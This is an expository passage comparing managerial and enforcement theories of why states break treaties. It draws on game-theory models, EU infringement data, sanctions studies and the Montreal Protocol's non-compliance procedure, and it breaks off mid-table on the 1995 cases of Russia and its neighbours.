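One of the few figures that Chayes and Chayes cite is open to the same objection. The political scientist Robert Keohane searched two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty interesting cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient and there was a serious question whether to honour it. American governments may rarely have considered breaking their word, but they may also have avoided making promises that were likely to become inconvenient.

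To account for a treaty's difficulty, Downs and colleagues use its "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose Aldova's neighbours were going to cut their use of the solvent by 40 per cent anyway, because a cheaper chemical had come onto the market. A treaty requiring a 50 per cent cut would then add only ten percentage points. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a treaty, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation at signing or from the earlier trend, though they admit that both estimates are crude.

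Several famous agreements look shallow by this standard. An American-Soviet agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing number but let both sides add missiles on submarines. Its successor, signed in 1979, required some reductions in launchers but would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Even the Montreal Protocol may have been shallow at first, since some economists argue that it mostly formalized cuts that polluters were already prepared to make.

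Downs and colleagues have more difficulty explaining the large arms reductions at the end of the Cold War, which were much deeper and had no provisions for enforcement. They are inclined to accept these as deep agreements that needed little enforcement, but they add that the cuts may look deeper than they were, because the baseline is the behaviour of a Soviet system that was disappearing. This is reasonable for the later treaties, but less so for the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, which was signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. If a researcher can revise the baseline whenever a deep agreement succeeds without enforcement, the theory becomes hard to refute.

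### Why deeper agreements need heavier punishment

Selection bias only makes the managerial evidence inconclusive, but Downs and colleagues also give a reason to expect deeper agreements to need more enforcement. They use a model of two countries that impose tariffs on each other's goods.

Each government benefits from protecting its own industries and suffers from the other's tariffs. Without a treaty, both set tariffs of 100 per cent. Both would gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain more by keeping its own high while the other cut. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

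Suppose that the two governments agree to cut their tariffs by the same percentage. The condition for the treaty to hold follows in a few steps:

1. While both comply, each receives a benefit in every period, compared with having no treaty. Call this benefit C.
2. A government that cheats while the other complies receives a larger benefit, D, for one period. Its extra gain from cheating is D − C.
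3. The other government then responds. Both go back to 100 per cent for n periods, during which neither receives any benefit from the treaty, and afterwards they resume cooperation.
4. Governments value a future benefit less than an immediate one. The discount factor is 0.95, so a benefit in the next period is worth 95 per cent of the same benefit now. This corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 per cent.

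Cheating does not pay as long as the extra gain is no larger than the benefits lost during the punishment:

D − C ≤ C × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ)

Each additional period of punishment adds less than the one before because it comes later. The sum in brackets therefore has an upper limit, even if the punishment never ends.

| Periods of punishment | Largest extra gain that the punishment can deter |
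|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 times the benefit of one period |
| 2 | 1.85 times |
| 10 | 7.6 times |
| 20 | 12.2 times |
| Endless | 19 times |

Downs and colleagues find that a 5 per cent cut in tariffs needs two periods of punishment to deter cheating. The extra gain from cheating must therefore be between 0.95 and 1.85 times one period's benefit from the treaty. Larger cuts need longer punishments, and a cut of 37.19 per cent needs permanent punishment. With cuts larger than that, a government gains more by cheating than it could ever lose through higher tariffs, so the treaty cannot hold unless the other government also threatens something else.

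The temptation to cheat grows quickly as tariff cuts get deeper. At 100 per cent, each government has the tariff that suits it best, given what the other is doing, so a small cut does it little harm, but each further cut does more harm than the last. In the simplified formula that Downs and colleagues give in an appendix, a government's loss from its own cut grows with the square of the cut. Cheating avoids exactly this loss, so doubling the cut makes cheating four times as tempting, while the benefits of the treaty grow much more slowly.

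The figure of 37.19 per cent depends on the particular numbers used in the model and can't be used to locate the limit in real trade negotiations. More generally, wherever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation, deeper agreements need heavier punishment, while a shallow agreement can survive on a threat so mild that an observer might not notice it.

In the model, the punishment also has to match the cheat's gain, whereas the law of countermeasures requires it to be proportionate to the injury. Suppose that Berent earns $20 million by continuing to use the solvent and does $5 million of damage downstream. Countermeasures that cost Berent about $5 million might be lawful, but they would still leave it about $15 million better off than if it had complied.

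Many agreements do not create a prisoners' dilemma. If countries agree on a common format for bank transfers, none of them gains by using a different one, so there is hardly anything to enforce. In a later article, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs stresses that game theory cannot determine how many treaties are of this kind. The two schools therefore disagree partly about how many treaties create a prisoners' dilemma, which the model has to assume.

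### Warships and trade disputes

Downs and colleagues next look at breaches. They argue that if few treaties tempt states to break them, but states often break those that do, breaches should reveal more about temptation than average compliance rates do. They choose prominent cases and say that these are not typical, so the cases can show that deliberate breaches matter but not how common they are.

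The Washington Naval Treaty, which took effect in 1923, limited the warships of the leading naval powers. It let members convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* were each 20 per cent larger than announced. Robert Kaufman, a scholar of arms control in that period, concluded that Japan broke the rules seriously, systematically and often in secret.

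Some of these examples are stronger than others. The United States could point to a clause that allowed an extra 3,000 tons for protection against aircraft and submarines, which is the kind of dispute over wording that the managerial school would expect. Downs and colleagues also mention the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which was 95 per cent heavier than announced, but Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had lapsed. The Japanese and Italian cruisers are better evidence of choice, because neither country needed foreign money or advice to build a smaller ship.

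The naval case also raises a problem for the managerial school's reliance on transparency. Chayes and Chayes argue that a high chance of discovery deters cheating even without sanctions, because a state expects to gain less if others will find out. But according to Kaufman, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to some that it knew about or suspected. Better inspection would have dealt with the violations it missed, but the others required someone to act on the information.

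GATT members also broke the rules for reasons that had little to do with incapacity. The European Community subsidised its oilseed producers, the United States restricted sugar imports, Japan restricted beef and citrus imports, and Canada limited exports of unprocessed salmon and herring. These were some of the world's richest economies. What counted as a breach was somewhat ambiguous, but Downs and colleagues think the main cause of the violations was pressure from domestic industries, which reward politicians who protect them.

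They also suggest that governments deliberately kept the penalties under GATT weak. Political leaders wanted free trade most of the time, but they expected that they might need to protect an industry in a severe recession. They could not specify these occasions in advance without giving other governments a loophole, so they made the penalty large enough to discourage frequent breaches but small enough to accept when the political pressure was extreme. In this explanation, each government tolerates deliberate breaches by others because it may want to commit one itself. Chayes and Chayes also expect members to tolerate some non-compliance, but they think the usual reason is that the offender has a good excuse.

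Enforcement became more important in trade. Between 1974 and 1994, the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half the cases it took to GATT, and some trade scholars credit this pressure with producing the WTO's stronger system. One drawback, Chayes and Chayes point out, is that a state that retaliates on its own authority departs from the agreed procedure for settling disputes. Downs and colleagues themselves think that successive rounds of negotiation did far more than GATT's dispute panels to keep certain kinds of dispute from recurring.

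### What the two arguments leave out

In the tariff model, governments can set their tariffs at any level. This is nearly true of real tariffs, since a government can usually lower one by changing a number in a customs schedule. But Aldova lacks the means to convert its factories, however long the punishment lasts. The model therefore supports enforcement against states that could comply, but gives no reason to withhold help from states that could not. The counterexamples have the same limitation, because they involve major navies and rich trading economies.

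The evidence for the managerial view comes largely from agreements that required modest changes. It shows that assistance and persuasion are often enough when states have little to gain from cheating, but not that they would be enough for a treaty that required governments to give up something valuable.

Deeper agreements also usually require more capacity, which the tariff model does not include. Banning the solvent altogether takes more inspectors, laboratories and new machines than a 10 per cent cut. A more demanding treaty is therefore likely to increase both the number of states tempted to cheat and the number unable to keep up, so members would need more assistance as well as more enforcement.

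There may be no general answer to whether most non-compliance results from inability or choice. Neither side of the debate has counted the cases, and the proportions probably vary with the obligation. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it controls. Chayes and Chayes report that most of the rest were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. Governments that break an agreement to cut tariffs will more often have the means to comply but be under pressure from their own industries.

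The model also assumes that each government can see whether the other has cheated, so it leaves out honest mistakes. Downs notes that when information is poor, a government may punish a breach that never happened, and the other may retaliate. To address this, governments can demand more evidence before they punish and impose a heavier penalty once they have it. This would also give Aldova some protection against members who mistake it for Berent.

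### How the managerial school could reply

Chayes and Chayes wrote before their critics, but their article contains several possible answers. One is that it is often wise to start with modest demands, so the shallowness of many treaties need not count against their view. Governments can join while they still lack money or expertise, and accept stricter rules as they gain experience. The ozone agreements developed this way. In 1985 governments agreed only to cooperate on research and similar matters. In 1987 they agreed to halve their consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, and by 1990 they had agreed to phase them out.

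The enforcement school answers that governments tend to strengthen enforcement when they deepen an agreement. Under GATT, the losing party could block a ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once in the treaty's history. When governments agreed to open their markets further and created the WTO, they made rulings and authorisation to retaliate automatic unless every member objected. European governments likewise strengthened the powers of the European Court of Justice as they integrated more closely. Downs reports a similar association between depth and enforcement provisions across fifty environmental agreements. This is evidence that governments consider enforcement important when they make deep commitments, though Downs acknowledges that they could be wrong.

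Chayes and Chayes also argue that if many members break a treaty, the original bargain probably did not reflect their interests. That must be true in some cases, and the sensible response then is to renegotiate. But it does not follow in a prisoners' dilemma, where a government may want the treaty to survive and still gain by cheating. Berent, for example, might be glad that its competitors have given up the solvent.

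Downs argues that sanctions can matter a lot even if governments hardly ever use them, because a successful threat never has to be carried out. If Berent converts its factories on time because it fears a trade ban, the record will show compliance and no sanction, just as it would if Berent had never been tempted to delay. Neither school can therefore settle the dispute by counting sanctions.

Chayes and Chayes are more persuasive when they say that theorists exaggerate the damage done by free-riders, states that enjoy the benefits of an agreement without contributing. Some members gain so much from a treaty that they will keep contributing even if others stop. A few breaches need not make the treaty collapse, so members have time to find out what went wrong before deciding whether to punish anyone.

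Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, changes in prices, domestic political change and new ideas have produced more cooperation and compliance than all dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They still defend enforcement, on the grounds that governments know more about how to use it than about how to change prices or ideas deliberately. This practical argument for keeping sanctions available leaves room for assistance that makes compliance cheaper, such as money for replacement technology.

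### When incapacity is partly a choice

Downs points out that inability and choice often overlap. Negotiators sometimes write a vague clause on purpose, because they can announce an agreement only by leaving a dispute unresolved. A later meeting to clarify the clause is then likely to fail over the same dispute. A government may also break a clear rule and then claim that it is ambiguous, and Downs thinks that a policy of accepting such excuses would encourage this.

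Capacity is partly a choice too. An official responsible for carrying out a treaty may do less than the available staff and money allow, because doing less is easier. The leaders above that official may not supervise the work closely unless voters or supporters care about it. Downs observes that politicians and business executives often find the capacity for better oversight after a scandal.

Downs therefore wants donors to handle assistance with care, so that states do not conclude that compliance can wait. He does not claim that assistance is useless, and his argument does not show that all incapacity is feigned. Even a government that neglected its inspectorate for years cannot produce trained inspectors within a week of being sanctioned.

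In fisheries, inability and choice both contributed to non-compliance. States often broke the rules of eleven international fisheries commissions, partly because they lacked the capacity for expensive catch monitoring. But Downs and colleagues report that many of the offenders were developed states that could have afforded it. They chose not to monitor catches because each saw little reason to restrain its own fleet when other fleets were likely to ignore the limits. Such a government might comply without being punished itself if it had good reason to believe that its competitors would comply too.

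### Oil tankers and combined approaches

Both schools have claimed the control of oil pollution from tankers as a success. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995) describes how the pollution arose. After unloading, a tanker would fill some of its cargo tanks with ballast water and wash out the others. About 0.4 per cent of the oil, or 400 tons on an average ship, clung to the tanks and mixed with the water. Captains pumped the mixture into the sea before reaching port because this was the cheapest way to get rid of it.

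From 1954, governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge. In the version of the limits Mitchell describes, a tanker outside protected areas may release up to 60 litres a mile and no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity per voyage. Inspectors could hardly check such limits on the open sea. According to Downs and colleagues, ships discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount up to 1978.

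In 1978 governments added an equipment rule, which required new tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks so that it never touched the oil. The extra tanks cost about $5 million per ship, plus $1,500 per voyage, and brought the owner no economic benefit, whereas careful handling under the old discharge limits could save $17,000 per voyage in recovered oil. Yet owners obeyed the equipment rule almost perfectly, while discharges over the old limits had been common.

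Chayes and Chayes stress that port authorities could easily check whether a ship had the tanks, while Downs and colleagues stress that the authorities could then detain the ship or bar it from port. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day, much more than a typical fine. This was still small compared with the cost of the tanks, and it would take 250 days of detention to reach $5 million. But the authorities could hold a ship until it no longer threatened the marine environment, and a tanker barred from port was of little use.

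*Regime design matters* (Mitchell 1994) combines these explanations. Both rules applied to the same countries over the same period, and the industry had strong reasons to break both, so Mitchell attributes the difference in compliance to their design. The equipment rule made breaches visible, came with credible sanctions, cost governments less to implement, and prevented pollution instead of punishing it afterwards.

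This design reduced both problems, inability and unwillingness. A country without patrol aircraft can still send an inspector aboard a ship in its harbour, and an owner has few opportunities to cheat when the ballast tanks are built into the hull. Port authorities also dealt directly with private companies, so no government had to punish another. A solvent treaty could similarly require machines that cannot run on the solvent. An inspector could check the type of machine much more easily than detect a week of illegal use.

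The two schools disagree less than their slogans suggest. Chayes and Chayes accept coercion for egregious breaches. Downs agrees that most agreements need little enforcement and that joint problem-solving is often the best response to non-compliance. He also uses "punishment" broadly enough to include withholding a promised loan or technology transfer, so conditional assistance counts as a form of enforcement under his definition.

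The members could pay Aldova's grant in instalments, releasing each one only after Aldova had installed the machines paid for by the last. Aldova would receive the means to comply and would lose the remaining instalments if it stopped trying. The arrangement would affect Berent less, because Berent would lose only money it never needed.

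## What do comparative studies find about assistance and sanctions?

The managerial and enforcement schools argued mostly from selected cases. Later researchers counted breaches across many states, and some of their best records come from the European Union (EU). Its executive, the European Commission, takes member states to court when they break EU law. Researchers can therefore compare how states that differ in administrative strength and political power comply with the same rules. But EU members are fairly rich democracies, so the results may not apply to a state with as few resources as Aldova.

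### How EU states respond to pressure

The European Commission first talks informally to a government it suspects of a breach, which clears up misunderstandings. If that fails, it sends a letter of formal notice and then a "reasoned opinion" that sets out its legal case. The last step is to take the case to the European Court of Justice, which rules for the Commission about 90 per cent of the time. Since 1993 the court has also been able to fine a state that ignores a ruling. The EU also offers help, including grants for environmental protection and struggling regions, extra time for new members and guidance on unclear rules.

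*Paths to Compliance* (Tallberg 2002) follows the European Commission's proceedings against twelve member states from 1978 to 2000. Of 15,577 formal notices, 38 per cent led to a reasoned opinion and 11 per cent reached the European Court of Justice. Between 1997 and 2000 the Commission proposed fines of 6,000 to 264,000 euros a day in 21 cases. The court had to impose only one, on Greece for dumping waste in Crete.

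Tallberg concludes that help and coercion work best together. The best evidence for coercion comes from the introduction of fines. Before then, the Commission could only start new proceedings when a state ignored a ruling, and ignored rulings piled up. The threat of fines reduced this backlog, which included an eleven-year-old judgment against France. However, the Commission also tightened its procedures in the 1990s, and the court gave individuals a right to compensation from states that broke EU law. Tallberg's figures cannot separate the effect of fines from the effects of these changes.

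States differed both in how often they received notices and in how long they held out:

| State | Formal notices, 1978–2000 | Cases referred to the court | Share referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1,970 | 396 | 20.1% |
| Belgium | 1,443 | 236 | 16.4% |
| Portugal | 1,230 | 63 | 5.1% |
| United Kingdom | 1,125 | 50 | 4.4% |
| Luxembourg | 1,083 | 130 | 12.0% |
| Denmark | 779 | 22 | 2.8% |

Portugal joined only in 1986 but received more notices than the United Kingdom. It let almost as few reach the court as the United Kingdom did. Börzel (2012) likewise found that Portugal tends to settle early, while Italy and Belgium sometimes hold out even after a second conviction. Frequent breaches followed by quick settlement look more like disorganisation than defiance. They also suggest Portugal's problems were milder than Aldova's. Most proceedings concern governments that were late or careless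 in writing an EU directive into national law, and a government can often fix that without buying machines.

Governments tend to blame their breaches on things beyond their control, so Tallberg uses a strict test of incapacity. A breach counts as incapacity only if the central government could not have secured compliance by itself, for instance because a region controls the relevant law. If the government gave in to a lobby it could have overruled, the breach counts as a choice. By this test, incapacity and choice were both common causes. Spanish authorities refused to carry out the EU's air pollution directives because of the cost, while Germany had no trouble with them because they followed the German model. Finland, on the other hand, faced 290 proceedings in 1996, largely because the self-governing Åland Islands had their own legislative powers. After Finland found a way to deal with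 this, the number fell to 44 in 1999.

### Political power and bureaucratic quality

Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues (2010) tested the two schools against each other on more than 6,300 violations of EU law in *Obstinate and Inefficient*. The team's 2007 working paper on the same question, *Recalcitrance, Inefficiency, and Support for European Integration*, covered 1978 to 1999. In it, they reported that a model combining power and capacity best explained the differences in compliance between states. Powerful states broke the rules most, and small states with efficient bureaucracies broke them least. France and Italy had about as much power as Germany and the United Kingdom but less efficient administrations, and they complied much less well.

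Börzel (2021), in *Why Noncompliance*, extended the analysis to fifteen states between 1979 and 2012. She counted the reasoned opinions each state received each year, which gave 440 observations. She measured power by how often a state's vote could turn a losing coalition into a winning one, and took bureaucratic quality from a published index of country risk. In her model, one more point of voting power is associated with about 7 per cent more reasoned opinions, and one more point of bureaucratic quality with about 4 per cent fewer. She rescaled both measures, so comparing these percentages does not show whether power or bureaucratic quality matters more.

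National income per head made no reliable difference to compliance. France and Italy are among the richer members and comply about as badly as Greece and Portugal. Börzel infers that, within the EU, a government's ability to use its resources matters more than how much it has. A compliance body should therefore be slow to treat a state's wealth or poverty as proof of whether it can comply.

Börzel's explanation is that powerful states are better able to resist pressure, which fits the long court battles of Italy and France. But voting power in the EU is an imperfect measure of unwillingness to comply, because it depends heavily on population. The Commission learns of many breaches from complaints by citizens and firms, so large states may be reported more often simply because they have more people to complain. Population can't explain the whole effect, since the United Kingdom was large and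 had a good record, but it could explain part of it.

Five of the fifteen states, Germany, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg, also break the rules more than their power and bureaucratic quality predict. Börzel adds domestic politics to the explanation. Governments with Eurosceptic voters can argue in negotiations that their public will not accept costly rules, so they have less to resist later. This helps to explain why Denmark and the United Kingdom complied so well, but it does not help to explain the record of Austria, whose public was almost as sceptical as the British.

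*Law and Order in the European Union*, a study of violations from 1978 to 2002, found, by contrast, that neither school can explain the differences between states, and that these differences depend partly on how much freedom a government has from its own parliament. Börzel also found more breaches where parliaments took part in putting directives into law, so the two studies' findings overlap. They disagree partly about how to classify a slow parliament. Tallberg treats it as a limit on capacity, but legislators who block a law because they dislike it are choosing not to comply, even if the prime minister is not.

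### Breaches that nobody prosecutes

All these studies count the breaches that the Commission pursued. Börzel (2001) warned that no data measure how often EU states actually fail to comply, and in her later book she compares the recorded cases to the tip of an iceberg.

The Commission's behaviour can change the number of proceedings. Kelemen and Pavone (2022), in *Where Have the Guardians Gone?*, found that new proceedings fell by 67 per cent between 2004 and 2018 and referrals to the court by 87 per cent, while the EU gained members. They conclude from about two dozen interviews with EU officials that the Commission's leaders held back because they feared losing governments' support for new legislation. Börzel thinks that compliance itself has improved since the mid-1990s, mainly because more EU laws now amend old ones and demand less change. She may be right about the earlier years, but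 after 2004 a fall in proceedings is poor evidence that either assistance or sanctions worked. Comparisons between states in the same year are safer, since Kelemen and Pavone found that the Commission reduced enforcement against all member states.

The records also mostly concern rules for the common market. In a review of *Why Noncompliance*, Finke points out that the EU has had much more trouble with compliance in sensitive areas, such as resettling migrants, limiting government deficits and protecting the rule of law in Poland and Hungary. A treaty that touches national security is likely to have more in common with these areas than with market rules.

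### Do treaties change behaviour or attract states that would comply anyway?

Outside the EU, compliance rates are harder to interpret. Simmons cites an estimate that governments comply with about 90 per cent of rulings in World Trade Organization disputes, and another that 34 per cent of alliance treaties over two centuries ended in opportunistic violation. Neither figure measures what governments would have done without the treaty. Hafner-Burton, Victor and Lupu (2012), in *Political Science Research on International Law*, add that some of the most effective agreements have very low formal compliance, presumably because they require more. Compliance rates are therefore subject to a selection problem, because states can agree to terms that are easy to meet and can choose whether to join at all.

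The best-known dispute in this research concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. States that accept it promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Members may delay accepting it for many years, so researchers can compare those that have accepted with those that have not. In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Simmons found that governments that had accepted the article were less likely to impose restrictions, and argued that the legal commitment made them more careful to protect their reputation.

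Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the states that signed already differed from the others before signing. The Fund encouraged members to remove their restrictions before they signed the article. Suppose that nine of ten signatories keep payments free, compared with three of ten other states. If eight of the ten signatories had already lifted their restrictions, signing can have changed the behaviour of very few of them. Von Stein used a statistical model that estimates the decisions to sign and to comply together, and found that signing had much less effect once she allowed for states' reasons for signing.

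Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered the same year by matching states that had accepted with similar states that had not, and still found that acceptance made a difference. Matching cannot account for differences that researchers cannot measure, such as a government's private intentions. Von Stein's method allows for hidden differences but depends on assumptions about how they work. Simmons later called the available methods "highly imperfect". Both effects are probably real, since a treaty can attract willing governments and also make it harder for a less willing successor to break the promise.

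Evidence from wars suggests that the threat of retaliation matters more than ratification alone. Simmons describes a study of twentieth-century wars by Valentino and colleagues, who found that ratifying the laws of war made no difference to whether armies deliberately killed civilians. James Morrow examined eight areas of those laws and also found that ratification alone did not improve conduct. But when both sides had ratified, each was more likely to respond in kind to the other's violations, and Morrow argues that this reciprocity supported restraint. Reciprocity can also spread violations once they begin.

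### How often do economic sanctions work?

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott produced the standard count of how often sanctions succeed. In the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, they judged sanctions successful in 40 of 115 cases since 1914, or about a third. They scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the target did what the sender wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, and counted it as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more.

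In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five, less than 5 per cent of all the cases. He thought military force had settled 18 of the others. In eight he found no evidence that the target had conceded, six were trade disputes or otherwise fell outside his definition of sanctions, and three were unclear.

Pape asked whether sanctions could replace war, so he did not count them as a success where force had decided the outcome. Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions had contributed, and Elliott replied that they can contribute alongside force. The eighteen cases settled by force are of little use for most treaties under either definition of success, because members will not go to war over a breach. But the trade disputes that Pape excluded are among the cases most like an ordinary treaty breach, where one government wants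 another to change a particular policy.

The success of sanctions depends heavily on their aim. In their 2007 edition, Hufbauer and colleagues again found a success rate of about a third, this time across 204 episodes. The rate was about half when the sender wanted only a modest change of policy, and about a fifth when it wanted to stop a military adventure. Correcting many treaty breaches would count as a modest change, but giving up a weapons programme would not.

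Both counts mainly cover imposed sanctions, so they miss most of the successful threats that Downs described and include an unusual number of stubborn targets. Daniel Drezner tested this in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), using economic and regulatory disputes in which the United States made the demands, and found that many ended with concessions at the threat stage. The EU's fines fit this pattern. Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi later assembled 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005 in which governments threatened or imposed sanctions. Even with data on threats, the success rate depends on judgement, because many disputes end in compromises that some researchers would count as successes and others would not.

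These datasets were not designed to record whether the target could do what the sender demanded. A sanction might fail because the target was determined not to comply or because it lacked the means, so a low success rate does not show how well sanctions work on states that could comply.

Sanctions can also do great harm without achieving their aims. In *The Lancet Global Health* in 2025, Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot compared death rates in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. They estimated that sanctions imposed without United Nations backing were associated with about 564,000 deaths a year, but found no statistical evidence of such an effect for United Nations sanctions. Governments under sanctions are often already in crisis, so some of the deaths may have had other causes, although the researchers tried to correct for this. The estimate is a reason for treaty members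 to begin with narrower penalties, such as the loss of a vote or a daily fine, which are much milder than broad economic sanctions.

### Does capacity-building raise compliance?

States with better administrations comply better, but that does not show that outsiders can improve a state's administration. Finland's improvement came from a domestic arrangement rather than a foreign grant. Italy's record also improved after it changed its procedure for adopting directives. The old procedure required a vote of parliament, and Italian governments seldom lasted long.

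Börzel found no relationship between a state's net receipts from the EU budget and its compliance. When she added data up to 2017, states that received more broke the rules more. She suggests that the payments are a sign of low capacity, since money goes to states that are already struggling. The correlation therefore doesn't show that payments worsen compliance. A fair test would compare states that received help with equally weak states that did not.

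The central and eastern European countries that joined the EU from 2004 come closer to such a test. Sedelmeier (2009) explains that both schools expected them to comply poorly, because their administrations were weak and EU law, which they had played no part in writing, was likely to fit them badly. Yet Börzel found that they comply better on average than older members with equally limited power and administrative capacity. The EU had given them money and advice for years before they joined, and had required them to adopt its laws before becoming members. Their record suggests that assistance with conditions can work, but it can't show what either the assistance or the conditions would have achieved alone.

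Assistance can also produce institutions that exist mainly on paper. *Aiming at the Wrong Targets* (2017), by Mark Buntaine, Bradley Parks and Benjamin Buch, found that World Bank projects to strengthen environmental institutions often set targets that were easy to verify, such as a new law or plan, instead of targets based on whether the institution did its job. If Aldova's donors pay for a laboratory, they should check whether it is carrying out tests.

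Two large 1998 comparisons of environmental treaties, both summarised by Tallberg, support keeping sanctions available. David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff's team studied eight areas of regulation and found that enforcement worked when governments used it, especially when the penalty was to withdraw assistance. The threat of losing ozone funding, for example, mattered in Russia and its neighbours. Harold Jacobson and Edith Brown Weiss found that sanctions played little part in the treaties they examined, but thought sanctions might still be needed as a last resort.

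### When capacity and will both matter

If states need both the means and the will to comply, a study of one tool by itself will tend to underrate it. In a hypothetical group of states, half have the means, half have the will, and the two are unrelated, so a quarter have both and comply. Assistance that raises the share with the means to 90 per cent increases compliance to 45 per cent, and so do sanctions that raise the share with the will to 90 per cent. Each tool alone adds 20 percentage points, but together they raise compliance to 81 per cent, a gain of 56 points rather than the 40 expected from adding their separate effects. Real states won't fit this example exactly, but weak results for sanctions or grants alone do not show that the combination would be weak.

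The EU data also include states that fit neither Aldova nor Berent. Italy has had an inefficient administration and enough power to resist the Commission. A grant would not stop it from resisting, and a fine alone would not train its officials. Greece has had similar administrative problems but much less power, so a milder threat might be enough once it had the help it needed. A compliance body that sorts every state into one of two groups will misjudge both countries. It should also reassess a state after supplying money or making a threat, because a state that has received the means to comply and still does not can no longer blame a lack of means.

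## How have environmental treaties sorted the unable from the unwilling?

Three environmental treaties have tried different ways of responding to states that are unable or unwilling to comply. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has one committee that can recommend anything from a grant to a loss of trading rights. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, on greenhouse gases, made one branch of its committee responsible for assistance and another for penalties. The Paris Agreement of 2015, also on climate change, has a committee that is allowed only to help.

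### How a case moves through the Montreal Protocol

The current rules are in the Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998), named after the Protocol's permanent staff. A case goes through these steps:

1. Another member complains and supplies evidence, the secretariat notices a possible breach, or a state reports itself. A state that reports itself declares that it cannot comply fully "despite having made its best, bona fide efforts" and explains why.
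2. If the case began with a complaint or a query from the secretariat, the state normally has three months to reply.
3. The Implementation Committee, made up of ten member states elected for two years, looks for the facts and possible causes. It can ask for more information, but it can visit a country only by invitation.
4. The committee drafts recommendations. The state concerned may not take part in the drafting, even if it sits on the committee.
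5. The Meeting of the Parties, a conference of all the members, decides what to do.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of measures* gives the options at the last step: assistance, cautions, and the suspension of rights and privileges under the treaty, including those on trade and funding. The list does not require members to try them in that order.

Governments that report their own non-compliance under the Montreal Protocol do so by saying they are unable to comply. Any government can say this, so what the committee asks for next matters more. In its early years it mostly asked for missing data. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure*, counted sixteen cases in which the committee invited a persistent non-reporter to explain itself. Four did not cooperate, but half of those questioned brought some data to the meeting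 or sent it shortly before. Some had faced real difficulties, but a government that could find its figures in time for a hearing probably lacked motivation as well as means.

### Developing countries and the Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol sorts states before any of them has broken a rule. Under Article 5, developing countries that use little of the ozone-depleting chemicals per head have later deadlines for phasing them out. The Multilateral Fund, financed by richer members, pays the extra cost of switching to substitutes.

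The 1990 London Amendment to the Montreal Protocol says that developing countries' capacity to comply will depend on financial aid and access to technology. A developing country that has taken all practicable steps but still cannot comply because this help was inadequate can notify the secretariat. Other members may not use the non-compliance procedure against it until a Meeting of the Parties has considered the matter. This rule is much more generous than general international law, and it gives donors a reason to pay what they promised.

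Countries can also lose the funding. In 1994 members decided that a country would lose its Article 5 status if it did not report its baseline data, the figures from which its cuts are measured, within a year of getting its national programme approved. The committee used this threat against Mauritania, and Victor reports almost immediate results. But he advises using such threats sparingly, because many developing countries joined for the money and to avoid trade sanctions against non-members, and some might leave if the money stopped. The threat is useless against members that receive nothing from the fund, but it still matters to those that do. According to the Ozone Secretariat, members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $360 million in new money.

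### Five countries make a joint statement

The system had no obvious place for the countries of the former Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union had joined in 1988 as an industrialised state, so Russia had to stop producing and consuming most of the controlled chemicals by 1 January 1996. It was also supposed to pay into the Multilateral Fund and could not draw on it. Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, reports that Russia owed the fund more than $54 million, although by some measures its income per head was lower than that of Brazil, which was eligible for help.

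In May 1995 Russia warned in a statement on behalf of itself, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine that they might be unable to meet their obligations. They wanted the Meeting of the Parties to give them five more years. The Implementation Committee instead treated the statement, together with a letter from the Russian prime minister, as a self-report, which brought all five under the non-compliance procedure.

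Victor doubts that the five countries came forward entirely voluntarily. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund outside the Protocol, was willing to pay for ozone projects in countries that were too industrialised to qualify for the Multilateral Fund. But before approving more projects in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, it wanted the committee and the Meeting of the Parties to endorse those countries' plans, so admitting non-compliance was a step towards getting money.

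The committee heard Russia first, on 25 August. According to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (1995), Russia presented a decree listing its first measures. The committee called this a first step but wanted production and consumption figures, a timetable for compliance and a list of recycling plants. The Russian delegate explained that the figures were scattered among several agencies and that there had been no strict border controls within the former Soviet Union until that year, but he said most of the data existed. The committee offered to help collect it and pointed out that the Protocol allowed estimates where there were no records, which left Russia with little excuse for sending nothing.

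Six days later the committee questioned the other four separately, and UNEP's report of that meeting shows how different their positions were:

| Country | What it told the committee | What the committee decided |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | It needed only a small amount of one chemical to service refrigerators, and hoped to buy it recycled | To accept its assurance that it would probably comply |
| Bulgaria | It needed about 500 tonnes a year from 1996 to 1998, and less if it received a grant | To recommend no action until the 1996 Meeting of the Parties |
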